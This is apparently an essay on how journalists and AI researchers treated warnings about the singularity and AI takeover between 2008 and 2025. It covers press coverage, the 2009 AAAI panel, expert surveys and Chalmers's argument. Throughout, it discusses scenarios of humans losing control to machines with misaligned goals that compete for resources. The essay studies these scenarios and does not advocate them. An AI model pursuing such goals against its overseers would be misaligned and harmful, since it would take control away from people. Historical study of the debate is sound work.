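That October Forbes called the speakers at the Singularity Summit "tech soothsayers", and in 2010 the Times published a long article about Kurzweil and Singularity University in its Sunday business section. Horgan's *Singularity Schtick*, in Scientific American, called the article a "puff piece" on a "cult". By his account, the Times reported that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his father, and that executives and investors competed for places on courses costing up to $25,000. The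 article's sceptic was the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who thought the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, and Horgan found him as "kooky" as Kurzweil.

Horgan himself objected that biology kept turning out to be more complicated than expected. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had seen few of the promised benefits. He was also not impressed by Kurzweil's famous admirers, since he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists whose accomplishments did not make resurrection or reincarnation more credible. The Summit's well-known guests were therefore unlikely to win him over. He wrote that all the predictions about the singularity "entail superintelligence and immortality". Although he had by then interviewed Yudkowsky and spoken at the Summit, he left out the prediction that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

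Some futurists also disliked the focus on Kurzweil. In *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil*, Dvorsky (2010) recalled that Kurzweil had been the celebrity of the day when he published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Dvorsky could not explain why the public had since lost enthusiasm for him when his ideas had hardly changed. If Dvorsky was right, the institute's tie to Kurzweil lost value during the decade. But Dvorsky relied on his own impression, and six months later *Time* put Kurzweil's prediction on its cover.

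Time (2011) gave the singularity its most sympathetic treatment in a large magazine. Lev Grossman told readers to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex" and called the singularity a serious hypothesis about the future of life on Earth. Yet he gave life extension six paragraphs and danger one paragraph of about a hundred words, plus a sentence on the possibility that computers will annihilate humanity. The paragraph reports Kurzweil's admission that nobody knows what an advanced AI would choose to do. Grossman added that such an AI "might not feel like competing with us for resources" and that one of the Singularity Institute's goals was to make AI friendly. The institute's argument about resources does not depend on whether a machine feels like competing. Grossman also quoted Good's paragraph on the last invention but, like Kurzweil, left out the condition about control.

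Grossman described the institute mainly through its Summit, where he found computer scientists, an expert on grey parrots, a stage magician and people handing out pamphlets about floating cities. He called the atmosphere "a curious blend of Davos and UFO convention". He gave the institute's own argument one clause and did not name Yudkowsky.

Radio coverage was more receptive to Yudkowsky. In January 2011 the American public radio network NPR broadcast a short report by Martin Kaste, "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", whose title echoes I. J. Good. In *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, arundelo told LessWrong readers that Kaste had interviewed Yudkowsky and others from the institute. One reader thought the report more pessimistic than other coverage, though not unrealistically so, but considered it progress because it took the singularity more seriously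 than a piece by the science writer Carl Zimmer had.

The SETI Institute, which searches for extraterrestrial intelligence, also interviewed Yudkowsky for a radio programme from a Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The hosts opened with the question of control, but framed it as whether machines would "wake up" and turn people into "protoplasmic peons". Yudkowsky's warning was about machines being indifferent to people, not setting out to dominate them.

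Scepticism about eternal life was still the easier story to write in 2012. In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the sceptic Michael Shermer wrote that his "baloney-detection alarm" goes off when a soothsayer predicts that the biggest event in history will happen in the soothsayer's own lifetime. He wished a futurist would for once pick the year 2525 or 7510. On an NPR blog, the physicist Gleiser (2012) joked that uploaded people of the future should keep backups of themselves in a safe place, in case an evil mind decided to delete them.

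### Which comparisons hid the argument?

The five articles below range in tone from Horgan's contempt to Grossman's fascination, but none explains much about the danger.

| Article | Opens with | Space for danger from AI | Doubts come from | Compares the subject to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE Spectrum, introduction, 2008 | The longing to escape death | One sentence | Neuroscientists and others, on consciousness and uploading | The Rapture, UFO stories |
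| Nordmann, 2008 | Exponential growth | One word | Nordmann himself | Prophecy, myth |
| The New York Times, 2009 | Robots, computer viruses and drones | Most of the article, chiefly on crime, jobs and weapons | Horvitz and his panel | The Rapture, the computer HAL, a 1975 meeting on the hazards of genetic engineering |
| Scientific American, 2010 | The Times article on Kurzweil | None | Horgan himself, on biology | A cult, Catholicism, Buddhism |
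| Time, 2011 | Kurzweil's computer music on a 1965 game show | One paragraph and one sentence | The biologist Dennis Bray, on the complexity of cells | The Rapture, a UFO convention |

The doubters in these articles argue that a capable machine will not arrive soon, that it will not be conscious, or that nobody will live forever. None of them addresses the claim that such a machine would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals.

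Journalists obscured the warning most when they presented the singularity as a promise of eternal life, because they could reply that people die and end the article there. Comparing the belief to religious faith had much the same effect. An apocalypse can bring destruction as well as salvation, but these writers used the Rapture only as a name for what believers hope for. Journalists who portrayed an eccentric subculture described who held the belief and what they handed out in corridors, which left little space for their reasons.

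Science fiction is the exception, because journalists did mention danger in connection with it. Zorpette's only sentence about danger was about science fiction writers, and Markoff assured his readers that HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off. But the danger in such stories usually comes from a machine that becomes conscious and turns against people. Yudkowsky and colleagues had also dismissed that idea, so readers who laughed at it unknowingly agreed with them.

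### An interview that printed the argument

Horgan eventually published one of the fairest accounts. Several years after the special report, he interviewed Yudkowsky again in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He admitted in the introduction that their first interview, in 2008, had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. This time he asked Yudkowsky how he differed from Kurzweil.

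In a long list, Yudkowsky said he did not expect the first superhuman intelligence to come from people merging with machines or from algorithms copied from the brain. He thought outcomes were not good by default, and that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times. He also believed the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. On this last point Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of Friendly AI, agreed with Nordmann, who had made a similar argument against singularitarians in general.

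Horgan then asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts about computers by psychoanalysing people. He said the issue is whether *k* in Good's argument is above 1. He offered three kinds of evidence that returns do not collapse around the human level. Chess programs kept improving well past the best human players. Natural selection does not spread mutations whose benefits are very small, so the changes that led from ape brains to human ones must have brought meaningful benefits along the way. Nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, which suggests the brain is far from the best possible design.

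This evidence makes it less likely that human intelligence is a ceiling, but it does not settle *k*, because chess is one narrow skill and evolution improved brains without the brains redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky called the debate "not a simple" one and described possible worlds in which the institute's work would prove unnecessary. Horgan could print all this without accepting it. He opened by comparing Yudkowsky with a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, but the comparison did less harm here because readers could go on to judge the reasoning.

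A journalist could also introduce the danger without the singularity. Kaste (2025) returned to the subject for NPR in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, which began with the question of what happens when people make an AI smarter than themselves and went straight to the difficulty of aligning it with human interests. Kaste again turned to people close to the institute, including Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

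### Three decades of the New York Times

Articles about the singularity will naturally feature its most famous advocate, so a handful of them cannot show how journalists wrote about AI in general. They also cannot show what readers believed afterwards, or how an editor would have treated the same warning from people with no interest in uploading. A larger sample helps with the first problem. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examines the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. Horvitz also convened the 2009 panel.

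Fast and Horvitz collected every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 of them, and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, both on five-point scales, and marked which of eight hopes and seven concerns it expressed. The hopes included better healthcare, education and transport, and the concerns included lost jobs, military uses and loss of control. The singularity was on both lists, as a source of benefits ("e.g., immortality") and of harm.

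Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or concern as present in a paragraph if at least one worker ticked it. When they tested this rule on military applications, 81 per cent of the paragraphs it selected expressed the concern. Requiring two ticks removed the wrongly selected paragraphs but missed 41 per cent of those that did express it. They preferred the looser rule because many of the categories were rare.

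The share of Times articles that mentioned AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz could not say why, though they noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and the front-page story about Horvitz's panel. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Meanwhile, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Fast and Horvitz plotted the yearly shares as curves and gave no figures for 2009.

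The hopeful tone that surrounded Kurzweil was therefore normal for AI coverage in the Times, but the paper also covered concern about loss of control, which was growing. As a rough check outside the newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the workers' labels to recognise this concern and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned AI. They found a trend similar to the one in the Times.

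However, this rise is based on few cases. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. Their category is also broad. Their examples are Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and the opening of Markoff's 2009 article, which describes systems that might escape control, from weapons to programs that chat with customers on the phone. A paragraph counts whether its author explains the risk or makes a joke about killer robots. Journalists raised the subject more often, but the figures don't measure whether they explained the argument any better.

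Fast and Horvitz also measured which subject labels the Times attached unusually often to articles about AI. "Longevity" and "nanotechnology" stand out in 2000–2004, when both were favourite themes of futurists, and "doomsday" stands out in 2010–2015. "Science fiction" appears in every period, and its link with AI was strongest in the early 1990s, before Vinge's essay had spread and years before Yudkowsky founded the institute. Journalists got the immortality story from futurists, but they were already treating intelligent machines as science fiction before the futurist movement began.

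## How did AI researchers judge the warnings?

The panel behind Markoff's front-page story was the closest thing to an official verdict from AI researchers, and it was sceptical. AAAI was the field's most prominent professional association, but according to Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile, it had given almost no attention to the social consequences of AI before it elected Eric Horvitz president in 2007. Horvitz had been friendly with I. J. Good, who he remembered calling many of his own ideas "partly baked". He noticed that people outside the field now treated Good's paper on the intelligence explosion as a Bible. He thought researchers should find out whether they could do anything in advance about a bad outcome, even if such scenarios were crazy or improbable.

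### Twenty-five researchers

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members AAAI lists, including the two chairs, were eminent in mainstream AI. Among them were Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, and Sebastian Thrun, who became known for developing Google's driverless car. Nobody on the list worked for the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, so the panel judged the warnings without the people who made them professionally.

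The members knew where the ideas came from. The panel's terms of reference cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity before mentioning films and Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics.

Three subgroups divided the work. David McAllester's dealt with the pace of progress, people's concerns and the control of machines, Milind Tambe's with nearer-term disruptive advances, and David Waltz's with ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of the 25 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic engineering. In July, members presented the work in an hour-long session at a large AI conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists Tambe and Waltz among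 the six speakers, but not McAllester, whose subgroup had considered loss of control.

### "Overall skepticism"

Horvitz and Selman published AAAI's interim report that August. An academic book on the singularity reprinted it in 2012, when the final report had still not appeared.

In their report, Horvitz and Selman treated the danger as a popular belief. They explained that McAllester's subgroup had explored concerns that lay people express and that science fiction has spread for decades. They put Kurzweil and others who write of a "technological singularity" at the utopian end of these beliefs, and people who fear the rise of intelligent machines at the other. They traced that fear to novels and films about robots out of control, without naming any author who held it. They mentioned "prior writings" on an intelligence explosion but named none of them, and they did not describe the argument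 that a machine with the wrong goals would compete with people for resources.

They then recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Doubting the first two is not enough reason to doubt the third, because people could lose control of a machine that never improved itself.

AAAI's report gives no probability or timeframe for this judgement and very little argument for it. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but the report doesn't include that explanation. It comes closest at the end, where Horvitz and Selman compare their meeting with the biologists'. In 1975 the biologists had only recently learned to modify genetic material, and a moratorium had just interrupted their research.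 AI, by comparison, had progressed steadily, and its researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The slow pace is a good reason to think that dangerous machines were a long way off, but it doesn't tell us whether people could control them.

The panel also conceded that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, because it would reduce unexpected outcomes. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, so that researchers could judge the likelihood and risks of each. In effect, they wanted somebody to work out when *k* in Good's argument stays above 1. But if nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood, the panel had little basis for telling the public that it was unlikely. A sceptic could answer that vague predictions of upheaval usually fail,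 and that the people who make them should define their terms. That would justify disbelief but not a campaign to reassure the public.

The panel responded differently to another speculative danger, that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study people over long periods and then act against them in secret. As far as Horvitz and Selman knew, nobody had yet done so, but the panel wanted research on defences "in advance of evidence" of such crimes. This danger extended a familiar one, since criminals already wrote computer viruses, whereas loss of control to an intelligent machine had no precedent outside fiction.

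### Disagreement on the panel

The panellists disagreed more than the phrase "overall skepticism" suggests. McAllester told Lance Fortnow, who wrote the *Computational Complexity* post about the panel, that the singularity would definitely happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones. The first was easy conversation with computers, which people would notice when automated help systems became actually helpful. The second was an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. He thought computers would need this second step before they could do everything people can do. Fortnow rejected the whole idea because he believed that people think in ways no computer ever can.

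McAllester later told The New Yorker that he was uncomfortable claiming to be 99 per cent certain of safety for fifty years: "That feels like hubris to me." People could share this view without thinking an intelligence explosion was likely, and even a one per cent chance of catastrophe within fifty years would justify far more work than anybody was doing in 2009. Selman remembered the general mood as "This is interesting, but it's all academic".

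Khatchadourian attributes the scepticism to open questions about an intelligence explosion. Nobody fully understood what intelligence is, whether it has an upper limit, or whether better software could raise it without slow learning from experience, and nobody had written a program that could substantially improve itself. These are better grounds for scepticism than any in the interim report because they bear directly on *k*, but they justify uncertainty about an explosion more than reassurance.

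The source of the warnings also counted against them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that panellists found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He added that many researchers changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception had begun to work. In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman wrote that some panellists believed non-experts had created a sense of urgency around the study, and gave Kurzweil's book and its forthcoming film as the example. Panellists therefore did consider who was giving the warnings, and they associated the warnings with Kurzweil. But Selman mentions the warnings' tone along with their origin, so his slides can't show how much the origin mattered by itself.

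Two replies accompanied the 2012 reprint. The AI researcher Itamar Arel thought the report reflected disappointment that a long-awaited breakthrough had not come. He argued that one might come fairly soon, cited deep learning as an example of promising work, and warned that dismissing the scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge, who was calmer, listed points of agreement with the panel and did not object to its scepticism. He wrote that nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

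Barbara Grosz of Harvard University, another member of the 2009 panel, gave a more balanced summary in her slides *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz, 2015). The panel findings she listed included that the field must pay attention to rising concern about superintelligence and that AI researchers disagreed about loss of control. Opinion had shifted by 2015, so the slides may reflect views from that year as well as from 2009.

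### Why the field distrusted large predictions

AI researchers had reasons for caution that predated the Singularity Institute. Their field began with extravagant predictions. In 1955 the organisers of its founding workshop, at Dartmouth College, expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance in a single summer. Two years later one of the participants, Herbert Simon, declared that machines would reach human intelligence "in a visible future". But programs that performed well in the laboratory proved useless in everyday situations, and the field entered the first of several "AI winters", periods in which funders and other scientists lost faith in it. Researchers responded by splitting the problem into parts that would be useful separately, such as vision and speech. Khatchadourian argues that this left outsiders free to imagine what a complete artificial mind would do.

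Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell give a similar account in a chapter of AAAI (2025), the report of a later presidential panel. They recall that many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" and preferred to stress how rigorous their statistics were. Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did so instead. On this account, researchers would have been wary of anyone who forecast superintelligence, whether or not that person also hoped for radical life extension, because futurists reminded them of promises their own field had failed to keep.

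Research on AGI had a low standing for the same reason. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the people who pursued general AI directly as a small minority, who typically called their work "AGI". Shane Legg, who according to TIME popularised the term with Ben Goertzel, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe", and that he still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences when he was starting DeepMind in 2010. Anyone who warned about AGI had to assume that somebody could build it, and so shared the poor reputation of those who were trying.

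Legg was in both groups, and he criticised the Singularity Institute's strategy for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil. In a blog post quoted in *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the institute seemed to think only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce a safe AGI. He thought that betting on one "highly constrained horse" meant almost certain failure. He proposed instead that an organisation back several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop the ones that made no progress.

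Bostrom told The New Yorker more bluntly that academics had kept quiet because cranks had traditionally occupied the subject, and they did not want to be confused with "flaky, crackpot type of things". This explanation suits him because it accounts for their silence without implying that they had found a flaw in his argument. But some researchers gave similar reasons themselves.

### Russell and Norvig, and Kruel's interviews

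The field's standard textbook treated the danger more seriously than the panel had. In the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, published in late 2009, the leading researchers Russell and Peter Norvig listed the end of the human race among the possible risks from AI. They described Good's argument and summarised Yudkowsky's proposal for Friendly AI, in which designers build in friendliness from the start while expecting their designs to contain flaws. A few lines away, they doubted Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating change, pointing out that other technologies had followed an S-shaped curve, on which growth eventually slows.

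In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist who also called himself a sceptic, began emailing researchers questions about AI risk for LessWrong. He told them that he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate academic awareness of the subject. *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 people who replied, including the AI researchers Nils Nilsson, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Legg, and a few people from other fields, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the series from 2011 to 2013.

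One early batch of answers came from Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories, Tim Finin of the University of Maryland and the AI researcher Pat Hayes.

| Question | Rohrer | Finin | Hayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI? | 2032, 2052, 2072 | In 20, 100 and 200 years | Not answerable |
| How likely is human extinction if someone builds AI badly? | Under 1% | 0.1% | Zero |
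| How likely is a human-level AI to make itself vastly superhuman within five years? | Under 1% | 1% | Zero |
| Should work on friendliness come before AGI, or get more money? | No more money | No | No |

Rohrer gave human-level AI even odds of arriving by 2052 but saw almost no danger in it. He called his numbers "wild-ass guesses". Hayes rejected the whole subject. He did not accept that intelligence comes in levels, and held that a machine that learns becomes better informed without becoming more intelligent. He blamed the public's exaggerated fears on "such nonsensical ideas as the 'singularity'" and named Kurzweil as an author of uninformed fantasies about AI.

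The institute's vocabulary may have influenced Hayes's answer. Kruel had asked whether researchers should first make AI "provably friendly to us", and Hayes replied that a manufactured system would have no emotional attitude towards people, friendly or unfriendly. Yudkowsky feared that kind of indifference. Kruel dropped the word "friendly" from his last set of questions and asked how important it was to research the risks. He also specified science, mathematics, engineering and programming as the human abilities he had in mind.

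Kruel also printed remarks from eleven experts who had declined to answer or to have their answers published. One wrote "I am a roboticist and not a futurist" and said they generally avoided speculation. Another would not express a firm opinion publicly but might be more forthcoming in a bar. A third thought the subject was best left to science fiction writers until a breakthrough by someone comparable to Newton or Einstein. Others had practical reasons, such as an employer's policy or questions that would take an essay to answer. One did argue that because many human-level people had worked on AI for a long time without producing a human-level machine, a human-level AI might not do much better at improving itself.

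These remarks show that some researchers thought speculation about AI was another profession's job or should be kept out of print. We can't tell from them how common that attitude was, because Kruel chose whom to approach, and people who dislike a subject are less likely to answer questions about it. Readers could also find reassurance in the interviews. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the AI institute IIIM about the replies of John Laird and Kristinn Thórisson, reports that the experts "fortunately" believed there were limits to what AI could do.

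### A survey that avoided the word "singularity"

Müller and Bostrom sent a more careful questionnaire to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. They avoided "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence" in their central definition because they worried that familiar terms would associate the questionnaire with particular groups or opinions. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This choice is evidence of the problem, since Bostrom expected some respondents to react to these terms before they considered the question.

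The disguise was incomplete, because the invitation included both men's names and a notice that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Two of the four groups had also attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and those groups were far more willing to answer.

| Group | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of such a machine | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" result |
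|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% (43 of 88) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences at Oxford | 65% (72 of 111) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 10% (26 of about 250) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29% (29 of 100) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 31% (170 of 549) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

"Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe, and respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. The overall figure of 18 per cent is a poor guide to the field, because two-thirds of the answers came from the two conference groups. The most cited authors are the closest match to the AAAI panel. Their mean answer was 8 per cent, which a few very worried people could have raised. They also put the chance of superintelligence within two years of high-level machine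 intelligence at only 5 per cent. That fits the panel's doubts about a sudden explosion, but an average 8 per cent chance of existential catastrophe is hard to reconcile with its "overall comfort".

The groups disagreed most sharply about whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into a computer. This technology, which underlies mind uploading, was a favourite idea of futurists. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, 46 per cent of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did. Those authors still saw, on average, some chance of catastrophe.

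People who thought the subject absurd may simply have ignored the emailed survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". He thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed no understanding of the failure of all work in AI. To check whether non-respondents held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them, drawn from the philosophy conference and the most cited authors. Only three then replied. The two from the most cited authors expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their group's median, but three replies are too few to show what the other 25 people thought. Among those who answered the original survey, 16.5 per cent said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 90 per cent.

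Earlier polls suggest that opinion was divided before the singularity movement existed. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Among those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 41 per cent of 123 respondents said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than fifty years. The two questions differ too much to reveal a trend, but Michie's poll is evidence against the claims that computer scientists always considered a machine takeover ridiculous and that futurists gave them the idea.

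Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, described a discussion that Russell organised in Beijing in August 2013 under the title "What If We Succeed?". Thrun and a recent AAAI president spoke, as did Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, whose colleagues had been absent from the 2009 panel. Bryson and others had wondered whether anybody would come, since it took place on a Friday afternoon after the last research talks, but it drew more people than many of the plenary lectures. The speakers argued over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. Russell urged researchers to prepare for success as biologists had done over biological weapons, while Thrun was extremely optimistic.

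### The AAAI's second panel

AAAI returned to these questions in 2025, in a report on the future of AI research that another president, Francesca Rossi, had commissioned. Seven members of the first panel served again, including Horvitz and Selman. In the chapter on ethics and safety, Conitzer and Russell wrote that the most prominent concern about future AI is "the obvious consequence of making machines more capable than humans". They cited Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should expect machines to take control. Horvitz and Selman had attributed this fear to popular novels and films in 2009. Conitzer and Russell's argument, about badly specified objectives and the resources that almost any objective requires, was much the same as the Singularity Institute's in 2010.

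Conitzer and Russell wrote that this reasoning had clashed with academics' "general aversion to futuristic speculation", and that willingness to speculate had long divided people who worried about AI. They thought recent progress had made some of the speculation "no longer futuristic". Russell had been raising the issue for years, and Rossi let each chapter have its own chairs, so the chapter is not a survey of the whole field.

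In a survey of 475 people for the same report, just over half of those who answered the questions on ethics and safety wanted researchers on immediate harms and researchers on long-term risk to coordinate better. Van der Weij noted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 77 per cent put AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. 76 per cent thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Many respondents evidently gave priority to managing AI's risks even though they doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. Members of the panel chose AGI as the first topic when they began a series of public discussions that December, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

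## Did the sceptics' objections address the risk argument or Kurzweil's forecast?

The AAAI panel gave few reasons for its scepticism, but several critics explained theirs at length between 2008 and 2012. Nearly all of them wrote about "the singularity", so readers had to work out whether a critic was rejecting Kurzweil's forecast, Good's intelligence explosion or the warning about machines with the wrong goals. Some people never made these distinctions. In the comments on *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’*, a LessWrong reader recalled discovering the singularity through something like Wikipedia's list of pseudosciences. The article was full of Kurzweil quotations and exponential graphs, so the reader dismissed the whole group of ideas, while still believing that people could build AI and that it would profoundly affect the world.

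### Chalmers's argument

In 2010, Chalmers tried to make such confusion harder by publishing the argument as three premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to pick a premise to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse.

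1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again unless a defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist within centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept the definition this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be true but nearly trivial.

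For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the result would count as AI. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so engineers should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and that extending the method will produce better AI. The third premise depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. This thesis plays the same role as the condition in Good's argument that *k* stays at 1 or above, and it is just as hard to establish.

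Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require a hardware trend. He distinguished it from a "speed explosion", in which ever faster computers design ever faster computers, and pointed out that either could happen without the other. He also measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so the neuroscientists who told *IEEE Spectrum* that nobody understands consciousness did not address his argument.

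Chalmers suspected that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had put academics off, and he responded by claiming less. He considered it conservative to forecast superintelligence within centuries. He concluded only that superintelligence will exist, and whether it would be dangerous depends on its goals. He leaned towards a view he named after David Hume, that a very intelligent mind can have almost any values. On the rival view, named after Immanuel Kant, a rational enough machine would correct bad values by itself, much as Yudkowsky had supposed until 2002. In *Introduction*, which opens a symposium on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) reports that most AI researchers also favoured Hume's side. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, also separates an "explosion thesis" from an "unfriendliness thesis" and gives separate arguments for each.

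### Is it near?

Many sceptics simply doubted the forecast date. Michael Shermer predicted in Scientific American that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be". Shortly before, he had to give a conference talk early because a computer scientist could not get a swarm of small robots to work.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made the case more carefully in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* noted that their article appeared shortly before that year's Singularity Summit. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, because neuroscientists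 had barely begun to understand human thought, even a good brain scan would not show how the brain's parts behave, and AI research showed no sign of exponential progress.

Allen and Greaves also had a general reason to expect slow progress, which they called the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They added, in passages collected in *Existential risk from AI*, that breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule and sometimes force scientists to reopen questions they thought they had settled. They accepted that a singularity might happen, but thought it was very far off.

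The following week, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he mocked, since he cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer exactly these criticisms, including the charges that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated. His complaint about Allen's reading was fair, but he had proposed in the book to get the software by copying the brain's methods, and Allen and Greaves denied that anyone would understand those methods in time. AI Impacts judged that neither this claim nor the one about AI research had enough support, because nobody had comparable measures of how fast the two fields were moving or how far they had to go.

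Allen and Greaves used the complexity brake only to argue for a later date, which does not remove the danger, and their argument does not concern the machine's goals. They could have applied the brake to a machine that studies intelligence, which would face it too. If each discovery adds more difficulty to the next than the machine's own improvement offsets, then *k* falls below 1 and the explosion dies out.

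The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had reached a similar view in 2008, a week after reading Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) shared Kurzweil's hopes, writing that he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing a button that would end loneliness, disease and death, but he did not share Kurzweil's optimism about technology. In his own field, people could often state a problem perfectly and still have no idea how to solve it, and he had learned to look for an easier question that somebody would have to answer first. He had also worked on AI as a student, partly under Bart Selman, later co-chair of the AAAI panel. Programming a team of football-playing robots had taught him a lot about passing a ball but little about intelligence. If forced to guess, he would say human-level AI was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for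 surprises.

Aaronson took threats to human survival seriously. One of his reasons for doubting a glorious future was the Doomsday Argument, which holds that if humanity had billions of years ahead of it, we would be surprisingly early members of the species. He thought people might well destroy their civilisation by exhausting the planet, but he did not expect a machine to destroy it. He saw nothing wrong with a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, as others should perhaps devote theirs to asteroid collisions. In 2008 the Singularity Institute was asking for little more than that.

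Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, because AI depended on research breakthroughs. He accused Aaronson of confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He said that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off, or impossible, both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. This is a good reply to a confident forecast that AI is millennia away, but it gives no reason to expect AI soon, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did.

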